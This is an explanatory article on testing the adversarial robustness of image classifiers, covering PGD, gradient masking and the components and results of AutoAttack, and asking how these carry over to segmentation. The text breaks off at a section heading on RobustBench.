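# Testing adversarial robustness: AutoAttack and other standards for image classifiers, and whether they work for segmentation and other pixel-level tasks

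## What a robustness test measures

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if its output stays correct when somebody changes the input slightly to make the model fail. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Most image models are not robust. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described deep networks that do well on ordinary test pictures but fail on altered copies that look the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that small worst-case changes can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

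Robustness tests are useful even to someone who doesn't expect a real attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, gives a second reason to run them: random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A search that looks for the failure may find it at once, and if a strong search finds nothing, that is decent evidence that chance won't produce a failure either.

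Image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, have an agreed robustness test called AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced this fixed combination of four attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, describe it as widely regarded as the standard. Other vision models do dense prediction, which means they produce an output for each pixel. A segmentation model labels each pixel as, for example, road, car or sky; a depth model estimates each pixel's distance; and an optical-flow model estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, wrote that classification has evaluation methods that "have stood the test of time", while segmentation needs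 significantly more effort than researchers usually spend. If they are right, researchers need to know which parts of the classification test still work for dense prediction and what should replace the rest.

### What the attacker may do

A robustness test needs rules, since an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. These rules are called the threat model, and Carlini and colleagues divide them into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

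The goal is usually any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), sometimes one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

The capability is usually a limit on how far each colour value may move. An ordinary image file stores three colour values per pixel, red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and most software divides them by 255 before the model receives them. The most common limit, ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 of the 255 steps. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. In symbols, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x such that

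$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where d is the number of colour values, and the set of images that satisfy the first condition is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. The limit applies to each value separately and there is no limit on the total. In a 512 × 512 colour image the attacker may change all 786,432 values at once, and people will usually still see the same picture.

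Real attackers don't have to keep the change to every pixel small. A sticker on a road sign, for example, changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest alone. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓ∞ threat model is "highly limited", but defend it because it is precise enough to allow measurement and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A good score is necessary for security in the wider sense but far from sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give "perturb pixels by at most 8/255" as an example of a simple, well-defined threat model, yet still consider robustness to such perturbations largely unsolved.

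Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has access to the model's parameters and uses them to compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Robustness tests usually assume a white-box attacker. This assumption comes from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, because a white-box attacker can ignore the extra information.

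### Searching for the worst image

Nobody can try every image in the ball. Attackers instead pick a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, called the loss, and climb it. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the same quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y .$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct class and $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to it. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.11 at $p_y = 0.9$ and about 2.3 at $p_y = 0.1$, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. The attacker wants a wrong prediction, and cross-entropy is a proxy for that. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. With three classes and $p_y = 0.4$, the loss is the same whether the other two get 0.3 each, which makes the prediction right, or one of them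 gets 0.5, which makes it wrong.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each colour value, whether raising it makes the loss go up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues used it once: they moved every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. This is the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick, takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each:

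$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is α, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π pulls any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. Take the red value of 120 again, with a step of 2 and a limit of 8. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would bring it to 130, and the projection puts it back at 128. (The name says "descent" although the loss climbs. One can read it as descent on the negative loss.)

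Adversarial training turns the same search into a defence: at each training step it generates adversarial examples against the current model and trains the model to get those right. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

in which the attack does the inner part and ordinary training the outer.

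### Why every score is an upper bound

A robustness test on a classifier measures its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered images right, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those 900. The model's clean accuracy is 90%, and its robust accuracy is 50%.

That 50% depends on the attack as well as on the model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising the term, and they meant accuracy under one specific thing, a PGD attack with a fixed step size. What one would like to know is how many images have no adversarial example anywhere in the ball. Write $\mathcal B_i$ for the allowed images around test image $x_i$, $A(x_i)$ for the one that the attack returns, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.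 Then

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{x'\in \mathcal B_i} \mathbb 1[f(x')=y_i]}_{\text{true robust accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb 1[f(A(x_i))=y_i]}_{\text{measured robust accuracy}} .$$

The inequality holds because the attack returns one point in the ball, and that point cannot be worse for the model than the worst point in the ball. A better attack can only lower the right-hand side towards the left.

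A successful attack proves that the model fails on the altered image, which anyone can check by running the model on it, but a failed attack doesn't rule out failures on images it didn't try. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry, since breaking a defence takes one working attack, while defending it means showing that none can work. Some methods prove a lower bound on robustness, so the true value lies between that bound and the attack's result. Carlini and colleagues surveyed these methods in 2019 and reported that they often needed too much computation even for modestly sized networks, and that the best defences without a proof looked far more robust than the best with one.

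Even without proof, some failed attacks are stronger evidence of robustness than others. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. The conjecture is reasonable for the networks they tried, but it assumes that the gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples.

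### Gradient masking

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can fail when a model's gradients don't lead toward adversarial examples. If the gradient is zero, PGD stays where it is, and if the gradient is noise, PGD moves in random directions. Either way, the attack ends without an adversarial example and the model gets a high robustness score, even though the ball of allowed perturbations may be full of adversarial examples. This problem, called gradient masking, is the classic reason robustness tests overestimate robustness.

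*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) showed that hiding a model's gradients gives little protection. The attacker trains a substitute model with usable gradients, builds adversarial examples on it, and then uses them against the defended model. One defence that made a model robust only to small perturbations let through up to 71.25% of these examples.

Masking can be unintentional. Suppose a defence removes noise from each image before classification, and this cleaning step has no useful derivative. PGD then can't compute a useful gradient through the cleaning step and classifier together. Athalye and colleagues solved this problem by running the cleaning step as usual but computing the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the resulting gradient is only slightly wrong, and it is good enough over many steps.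 Randomness inside the model or a very long chain of computations can also make the gradient unreliable.

They then examined the defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. There were nine, all of which had passed peer review with evaluations that looked thorough. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven ended at 0% accuracy. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the model of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

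Several checks can reveal gradient masking. A black-box attack has less information than a white-box one and should do worse, so if it does better, something is wrong with the gradients. A larger ε should produce more successes. With no limit on ε, every attack should reach 100% success, because the attacker can replace the whole image. If any of these checks fails, the score mostly reflects problems with the attack and is little evidence about the model. Passing them all is reassuring, though Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not catch every case.

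### One label for every pixel

Everything so far assumes one label per image. A segmentation model gives each pixel a score for each of K classes, and the class with the highest score becomes that pixel's label. The output is a label map the same size as the image.

The simplest way to grade the map is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct label. It flatters models that do well on large areas, so most work on segmentation also reports intersection over union (IoU). For a single class,

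$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

where TP (true positives) counts the pixels of the class that the model labelled correctly, FP (false positives) the pixels that it wrongly gave to the class, and FN (false negatives) the pixels of the class that it missed. The mean over all classes is the mIoU.

An image might have ten pixels, of which seven show road, two show a car and one shows a pedestrian. Before the attack, the model makes one mistake, labelling a car pixel as road. The attack changes only the predicted label of the pedestrian pixel, which also becomes road.

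| Class | True pixels | IoU before the attack | IoU after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 7 | 7/(7+1+0) = 0.875 | 7/(7+2+0) = 0.778 |
| Car | 2 | 1/(1+0+1) = 0.5 | 1/(1+0+1) = 0.5 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 1/(1+0+0) = 1 | 0/(0+0+1) = 0 |
| Mean (mIoU) | | 0.792 | 0.426 |

Pixel accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but mean intersection over union (mIoU) falls by almost half because it gives the pedestrian class the same weight as the road class. An attack designed to lower pixel accuracy may target different pixels from one designed to lower mIoU.

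Real images are larger, and this is where the two kinds of test part ways. To beat a classifier, the attacker has to change one decision. To beat a segmentation model completely, the attacker has to change the label of every pixel with one and the same perturbation. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, put the number of decisions at 100,000 or more and call the task "a much harder optimization problem". At 1024 × 512 pixels, the size at which Halmosi and colleagues tested models on street scenes, it is 524,288. The usual approach keeps PGD as it is and replaces the loss of the image by a sum over its pixels a:

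$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_a L\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big).$$

Each step then follows the sum of all the pixels' gradients. These gradients can point in different directions, so a step that causes one pixel to be misclassified may push another back towards its correct label.

For a segmentation model, the score is still an upper bound on robustness, but a weak attack can inflate it in a new way. An attack on a classifier either breaks an image or doesn't, so a weak one overstates robustness only through the images it fails to break. An attack on a segmentation model can partly succeed on every image. If it flips 60% of the pixels in each image, when a better attack would have flipped 95%, the measured robust pixel accuracy is 40% instead of 5%. The score alone doesn't show that the attack was weak. According to Matyasko and colleagues, the first attacks on segmentation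 models were classification attacks with the loss averaged over pixels, and their poor results led people to believe that segmentation models were inherently more robust than classifiers. Stronger attacks, designed for many pixels at once, later showed that segmentation models were just as vulnerable.

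## Running AutoAttack on an image classifier

Weak attacks, often PGD with poor settings, made classifiers look more robust than they were long before anyone drew conclusions about segmentation. Running PGD requires choosing a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a bad choice produces a high score that looks the same as a robust model's. Croce and Hein found poor evaluations even where researchers had tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues. They attributed this to having to retune attacks for every new defence, so they designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. The user supplies a model, labelled test images and a radius ε, and the program runs four attacks with fixed settings.

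| Attack | What it uses | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Gradient of the cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD | Gradient of the targeted DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | Gradient of the difference between two class scores | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | Class scores only, no gradients | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

A query is one evaluation of the model on one image.

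### Auto-PGD and its step size

No single PGD step size suits every model. Croce and Hein ran PGD with cross-entropy against dozens of published defences. On one CIFAR-10 model, a step of 2ε was much more effective, leaving 4.4% robust accuracy compared with 17.0% for a step of ε/10. On another, the smaller step was more effective, leaving 7.3% compared with 17.2%. Extra iterations don't make up for a badly chosen step size, because the loss soon levels off when the step is fixed.

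Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls. Each iteration computes the point z that ordinary PGD would move to, and then blends that move with the previous one:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \eta^k\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k)\big)\Big),$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\Big).$$

Here η is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. The last term is the momentum, which carries a quarter of the previous move into the next. Suppose a red value has gone from 118 to 120 and the step is 4. If the gradient points upwards again, plain PGD goes to 124 and APGD goes to 120 + 3 + 0.5 = 123.5. If the gradient points downwards, PGD goes to 116 and APGD goes to 117.5. Momentum damps sudden reversals, which matters most in the early iterations, when the steps are large.

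The starting step is 2ε. For ε = 8/255 that is 16 of the 255 colour steps, enough to carry a value from one edge of its allowed range to the other. APGD then reviews the step size at a series of checkpoints, which come at fixed fractions of the iteration budget:

$$p_0 = 0,\quad p_1 = 0.22,\quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\}.$$

Each gap is 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. With 100 iterations the gaps are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of them APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

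1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised it for the step size to survive.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

The 75% rule alone would miss a search that cycles without making progress. For example, a search that kept repeating three small increases in the loss and then one large decrease would always satisfy the rule. The condition on the highest loss detects this case.

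After halving the step size, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to start from the best image. The search therefore shifts from exploring the whole ball to refining a single candidate. The checkpoints scale with the iteration budget, so a run of 1,000 iterations reaches its first checkpoint only at iteration 220. Croce and Hein observed that the loss rises more slowly in longer runs but ends higher.

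Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes each) on 43 models. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with 54.8% robust accuracy left by the best fixed setting and 54.0% by APGD. But nobody knows in advance which fixed setting will work on a new model, and APGD removes the need to guess. APGD lost mainly on models where a constant step of 2ε did best, which Croce and Hein attribute to gradient masking. They suggest that on such models, PGD with huge steps works like a somewhat informed random search.

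### Vanishing gradients and the DLR loss

Changing the loss made a bigger difference than changing the step size. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of cross-entropy then compares each wrong class's logit with the correct one and weights the comparison by the wrong class's probability:

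$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

If the model assigns the correct class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, and so are all the weights in this sum.

Suppose a classifier with four classes gives an image the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), where the first belongs to the correct class. The probabilities are about 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, and PGD has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 doesn't change their order, so the model makes the same predictions on every image and has the same adversarial examples. But the second probability falls to about $10^{-87}$, and the smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores 0 for it and 1 for the correct class, and every weight in the gradient becomes exactly zero. PGD uses only the sign of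 the gradient, so it would still work if the gradient were tiny, but a zero gradient gives it no direction to follow.

The scale of a real defence's logits can make PGD on the cross-entropy loss greatly overstate its robustness. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose only defence was a new training loss in place of cross-entropy. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% robust accuracy with a step of either ε/10 or ε/2. They then divided the logits by a million, which changes no prediction, and the same attack left 12.9% with the small step and 2.5% with the large one. The defence's inventors knew that cross-entropy worked badly on their model, so they had attacked it through their own loss instead, but the 31.4% they reported was still far too high.

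One remedy is to work with the logits directly. The loss of Carlini and Wagner, known as the CW loss, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) it equals −2. It skips the softmax, but it still grows with the logits, to −200 after the multiplication, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause masking here too. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another difference of logits:

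$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit, $z_{(2)}$ the second largest, and so on. In the example this gives (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. After multiplication by 100 it gives −200/400, again −0.5, and adding the same number to every logit changes nothing either. For a correctly classified image the value lies between −1 and 0, and it turns positive when the prediction is wrong.

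The denominator also affects which changes the attack favors. With logits (5, 3, 3, 0), the margin is 2 as before, but the loss is −2/2 = −1, the worst value an attacker can get. The loss is higher when one wrong class has a larger logit than the other wrong classes, so the attack favors raising a single wrong class, which is how an attacker changes the prediction.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

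$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x,y,t) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and the second class as the target, this loss is −2/4.5, or about −0.44. The new denominator is necessary because the old one would cancel the numerator when the target is the third-ranked class. The loss would then be (1 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −1, and its gradient would be zero until the ranking changed.

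The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack counts any wrong prediction as a success, not just the target, so in effect the targets make it search in nine different directions. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, nine targets left a lower robust accuracy than five random starts of the untargeted DLR attack in 35 of 36 cases, in three of them by more than 11 points. The targeted attack had four more runs, but four more random starts would hardly account for a gap that large. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually stronger.

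Across the 43 models, APGD left 54.0% robust accuracy on average with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the CW loss and 48.5% with the untargeted DLR loss. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered robust accuracy by more than five points, while the automatic step size lowered it by one or two. The CW loss was nearly as strong as DLR on average but less reliable, since it left robust accuracy 21 points higher on one model and never beat DLR by more than 5. AutoAttack still keeps one run with cross-entropy, which did best against models with random components. When a model's prediction varies from one evaluation to the next, an image just past the decision boundary may well be classified correctly next time. Cross-entropy makes this less likely because it keeps lowering the correct class's probability after the image crosses the boundary.

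Because of these formulas, the targeted loss needs at least four classes and the model has to return logits. If the model returns probabilities, the rounding to 0 and 1 happens before the attack computes any loss, and even DLR can't undo it.

### FAB and the nearest decision boundary

APGD searches the ball for an input that the classifier gets wrong. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that makes the prediction wrong, without a fixed radius. AutoAttack counts this as a success if the change is no larger than ε.

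A decision boundary is the set of images on which two classes tie. For a deep network this is a complicated surface, and FAB replaces it near the current image by a flat one, computed from the gradients. In the ℓ∞ case, the estimated distance to the boundary between the correct class y and another class t is

$$d = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y\|_1},$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of all the gradient's entries. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and these absolute values sum to 100. If every colour value moves by 0.02 in the harmful direction, the lead shrinks by 0.02 × 100 = 2 and is gone. The estimate is therefore 0.02, or about 5 of the 255 colour steps. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes the numerator and the denominator alike and leaves the distance as it was, so FAB avoids the trap that cross-entropy falls into. On the network where PGD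 left 90.2%, Croce and Hein got down to 0.3% with FAB, without rescaling anything.

The flat surface is only an approximation, so FAB repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the flat boundary at the current image.
2. Find the point on it nearest to the current image and the point on it nearest to the original image, and move to a weighted mix of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the original's point had a weight of at most 10%. That small weight keeps the search from drifting away.
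3. Overshoot slightly, by 5% in those experiments, because the true boundary may lie just beyond the flat one.
4. If the prediction is now wrong, record the image if it is the closest so far, and go back a tenth of the way towards the original.

Going back brings the image near the boundary again, and the next round usually crosses it a little closer to the original. FAB thus moves along the boundary towards the point nearest to the original. A single run covers every radius. If the smallest change it finds for an image is 5.3 colour steps, the model fails on that image at ε = 8/255, but FAB found no failure at 4/255.

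The original FAB compares the boundaries of all wrong classes at every iteration, which requires the gradient of every logit (1,000 on ImageNet). The targeted version in AutoAttack chooses one wrong class beforehand and needs only the gradient of the difference between that class's logit and the correct class's. It runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

FAB depends on gradients as much as APGD does, and it can fail completely when they are useless. It also works poorly on randomized models because its adversarial examples lie on or just beyond the decision boundary, where a slight random change in the model's output can restore the correct answer.

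### Square Attack and the search without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, uses no gradients. It changes a random square of the image, evaluates the model, and keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class has shrunk. It repeats this until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

The search begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted at random by +ε or −ε in each of the three colours. From then on, every colour value differs from its original by exactly ε, unless the original is too close to 0 or 255 to move that far. With ε = 8, a red value of 120 always becomes either 112 or 128. Each new square sets all the red values inside it to their upper limit or all of them to their lower limit, and likewise for green and blue.

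The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack the first ones cover 80% of the image, which on a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 × 32 pixels means a side of 29 pixels. The area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations, and the last squares are 4 pixels wide. (The schedule was made for 10,000 queries and has two more halvings, which AutoAttack never reaches because it stops at 5,000.)

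The square shape and the stripes both reduce the number of queries the attack needs. On a standard ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average when they changed pixels in squares of uniform sign, compared with 401 when they scattered the same number of changed pixels over the image with random signs. They argue that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters, react most strongly to a change that fills a whole filter. On another ImageNet network, the median was one query, which means the stripes alone fooled it at least half the time.

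As expected of a black-box attack, Square Attack does worse than white-box attacks on models with good gradients, but it is useful on models without them. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained for the ℓ∞ ball, under the ℓ2 threat model, which limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. At a radius of 2.5, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 69.2% with one starting point and 36.0% with a hundred, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4% in one run.

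### The cascade

AutoAttack runs the attacks in the order APGD-CE, targeted APGD, targeted FAB, Square Attack. Once an attack has made the model misclassify an image, the program sets the image aside and no later attack touches it. The final score is the share of images that the model still gets right after all four, or in symbols

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\; \min_{a\in\{1,\dots,4\}} \mathbb 1\big[f(A_a(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

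where $A_a(x_i)$ is the image that attack a returns. For a deterministic model, running every attack on every image would give the same number. The cascade just saves work, and it can do so because one wrong label settles the matter for a classifier, which isn't true of a segmentation model.

The settings determine how much compute this saves. An APGD iteration takes one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A FAB iteration takes three passes, and a Square Attack query takes one. An image that withstands all four attacks therefore takes about 200 + 1,800 + 2,700 + 5,000 = 9,700 passes, more than half of them in Square Attack. An image that falls to APGD-CE takes at most 200, so robust models take more compute to test.

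Models with random components need a modified version of AutoAttack. For these models, Croce and Hein left out FAB, used the untargeted losses, and averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step. They ran Square Attack for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000 and accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 evaluations.

### The test of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at leading conferences. Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, and the other nine evaluations were of randomised defences.

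In the AutoAttack paper's results table, 48 of the 49 deterministic models scored lower than their inventors had claimed. Thirteen lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The one exception scored 52.84% against a claim of 52.81%, and its inventors had already tested it with a form of PGD using 180 restarts. All nine randomised evaluations also came out lower than claimed, seven of them by more than 10 points. The paper's abstract also reports one exception, but its introduction reports two, falling to one under a version of AutoAttack that needs more compute.

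Some of the small losses mean little, because some of the original papers had used only part of the test images. The large losses can't be explained that way. Five CIFAR-10 models show how differently the four attacks can behave (robust accuracy in %, at a radius of 8/255, or 0.031 for the last row):

| Defence | Unattacked | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Claimed |
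|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| New training loss, no adversarial training | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

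On the model of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a point of each other and Square Attack breaks fewer images, as expected for a model whose gradients aren't masked. The reported robust accuracy of bilateral adversarial training was 20 points higher than that model's, but AutoAttack measured it as 17 points lower. The best single attack left the bilateral model with 29.1% accuracy, and all four together left it with 26.9%, because different attacks broke different images.

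In the k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the others to zero. A small change to the image can alter which activations are kept and make the output jump, so gradients carry little information about how the output will change. FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, 12 points lower than any gradient attack did.

Targeted APGD is the most dependable of the four. It was always less than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the others was at least 58 points behind on some model.

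### Leaving attacks out

If targeted APGD does most of the work, perhaps the other attacks are a waste of time. In 2025 Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?*, tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They ran growing portions of the cascade against three adversarially trained models and one with obfuscated gradients, which is another name for masked ones. The success rate is the share of the images for which the attacks found an adversarial example. Under the ℓ∞ threat model, with neither random starting points nor gradient averaging, the results for a large adversarially trained network of the WideResNet type and for the obfuscated model were these:

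| Attacks run | WideResNet: success rate | Passes per image | Seconds | Obfuscated model: success rate | Passes per image | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 0.286 | 196 | 74 | 0.643 | 142 | 22 |
| + targeted APGD | 0.322 | 1,440 | 556 | 0.756 | 629 | 193 |
| + targeted FAB | 0.322 | 3,290 | 1,258 | 0.756 | 1,267 | 359 |
| + Square Attack | 0.322 | 6,683 | 2,449 | 0.865 | 1,818 | 672 |

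On the WideResNet, targeted APGD broke 36 images that APGD-CE had missed. FAB and Square Attack broke no more, but they more than quadrupled the run time, from 556 to 2,449 seconds. Since 678 of the 1,000 images reached Square Attack and withstood all 5,000 of its queries, the cascade should add 3,390 passes per test image, and the measured increase was 3,393.

The results were similar on the other two adversarially trained models. FAB succeeded on one more image in 1,000 on one of them and no more on the other, and Square Attack added no successes on either. Melis and colleagues also switched random starting points and gradient averaging on and off, which changed the final success rate on these three models by at most 0.2 percentage points.

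The obfuscated model is a k-winners-take-all network, the same kind of defence as in the last row of the 2020 results. FAB again added nothing, but Square Attack raised the success rate from 0.756 to 0.865. Without Square Attack, the test would have overestimated the model's robustness at 24.4% instead of 13.5%.

Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for ordinary robust models and the full set for models suspected of gradient obfuscation. They acknowledge that their evidence is narrow, since it covers only four models and part of one dataset. The other attacks broke no additional images out of 1,000, but that is compatible with a true gain of up to about 0.3 points from running them. The much larger 2020 test mostly supports the recommendation. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, robust accuracy under full AutoAttack was at most 0.24 points lower than under targeted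 APGD alone.

The advice would have failed on MNIST. In the 2020 test, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy more than targeted APGD did on eight of the nine MNIST models, by up to 5.6 points, and both attacks lowered it to zero on the ninth. One of the eight was the model of Mądry and colleagues, who had not tried to hide its gradients.

A harder problem with the advice is that it relies on someone suspecting obfuscation, and a defence can mask its gradients without its inventors noticing. Square Attack is one of the best ways to find out, and it doesn't have to run on every image. On the obfuscated model, it broke 109 of the 244 images that had survived the other attacks. Had Melis and colleagues tried it on ten of those survivors picked at random, the chance of breaking none would have been well under 1%, and the test would have needed at most 50,000 queries. The full run on the WideResNet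 took about 3.4 million. A small sample will reveal severe masking but not a gap of one or two percentage points, so a close comparison between models still requires all the images. Croce and Hein have also built automatic checks into AutoAttack, which since September 2021 flag models for which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient.

The case for keeping FAB is the weakest, so it is a better choice to drop than Square Attack when time is short. In Melis and colleagues' runs, FAB never fooled the classifier on more than one extra image in 1,000, and it failed along with APGD when gradients were useless. However, it was useful against some defences of 2020, such as bilateral adversarial training, where it was the best single attack.

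Switching to a more efficient attack is a better way to save time than deleting parts of AutoAttack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes an attack that chooses starting points based on what worked before on the same model and stops early on images that seem too hard to attack. On nearly 50 models, it reached lower robust accuracy than existing methods with about a tenth of the iterations.

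The standard budget may be too small for a model that masks its gradients. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on the k-winners-take-all network, robust accuracy fell from 20.4% to 8.0%, measured on 500 images. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, may reduce robust accuracy further.

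A shortened AutoAttack still gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is looser, so the result isn't comparable with full AutoAttack scores. If one model has 61% accuracy after two of the attacks and another has 60% after all four, we can't tell which is more robust.

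## Judging a classifier's score: RobustBench and adaptive attacks

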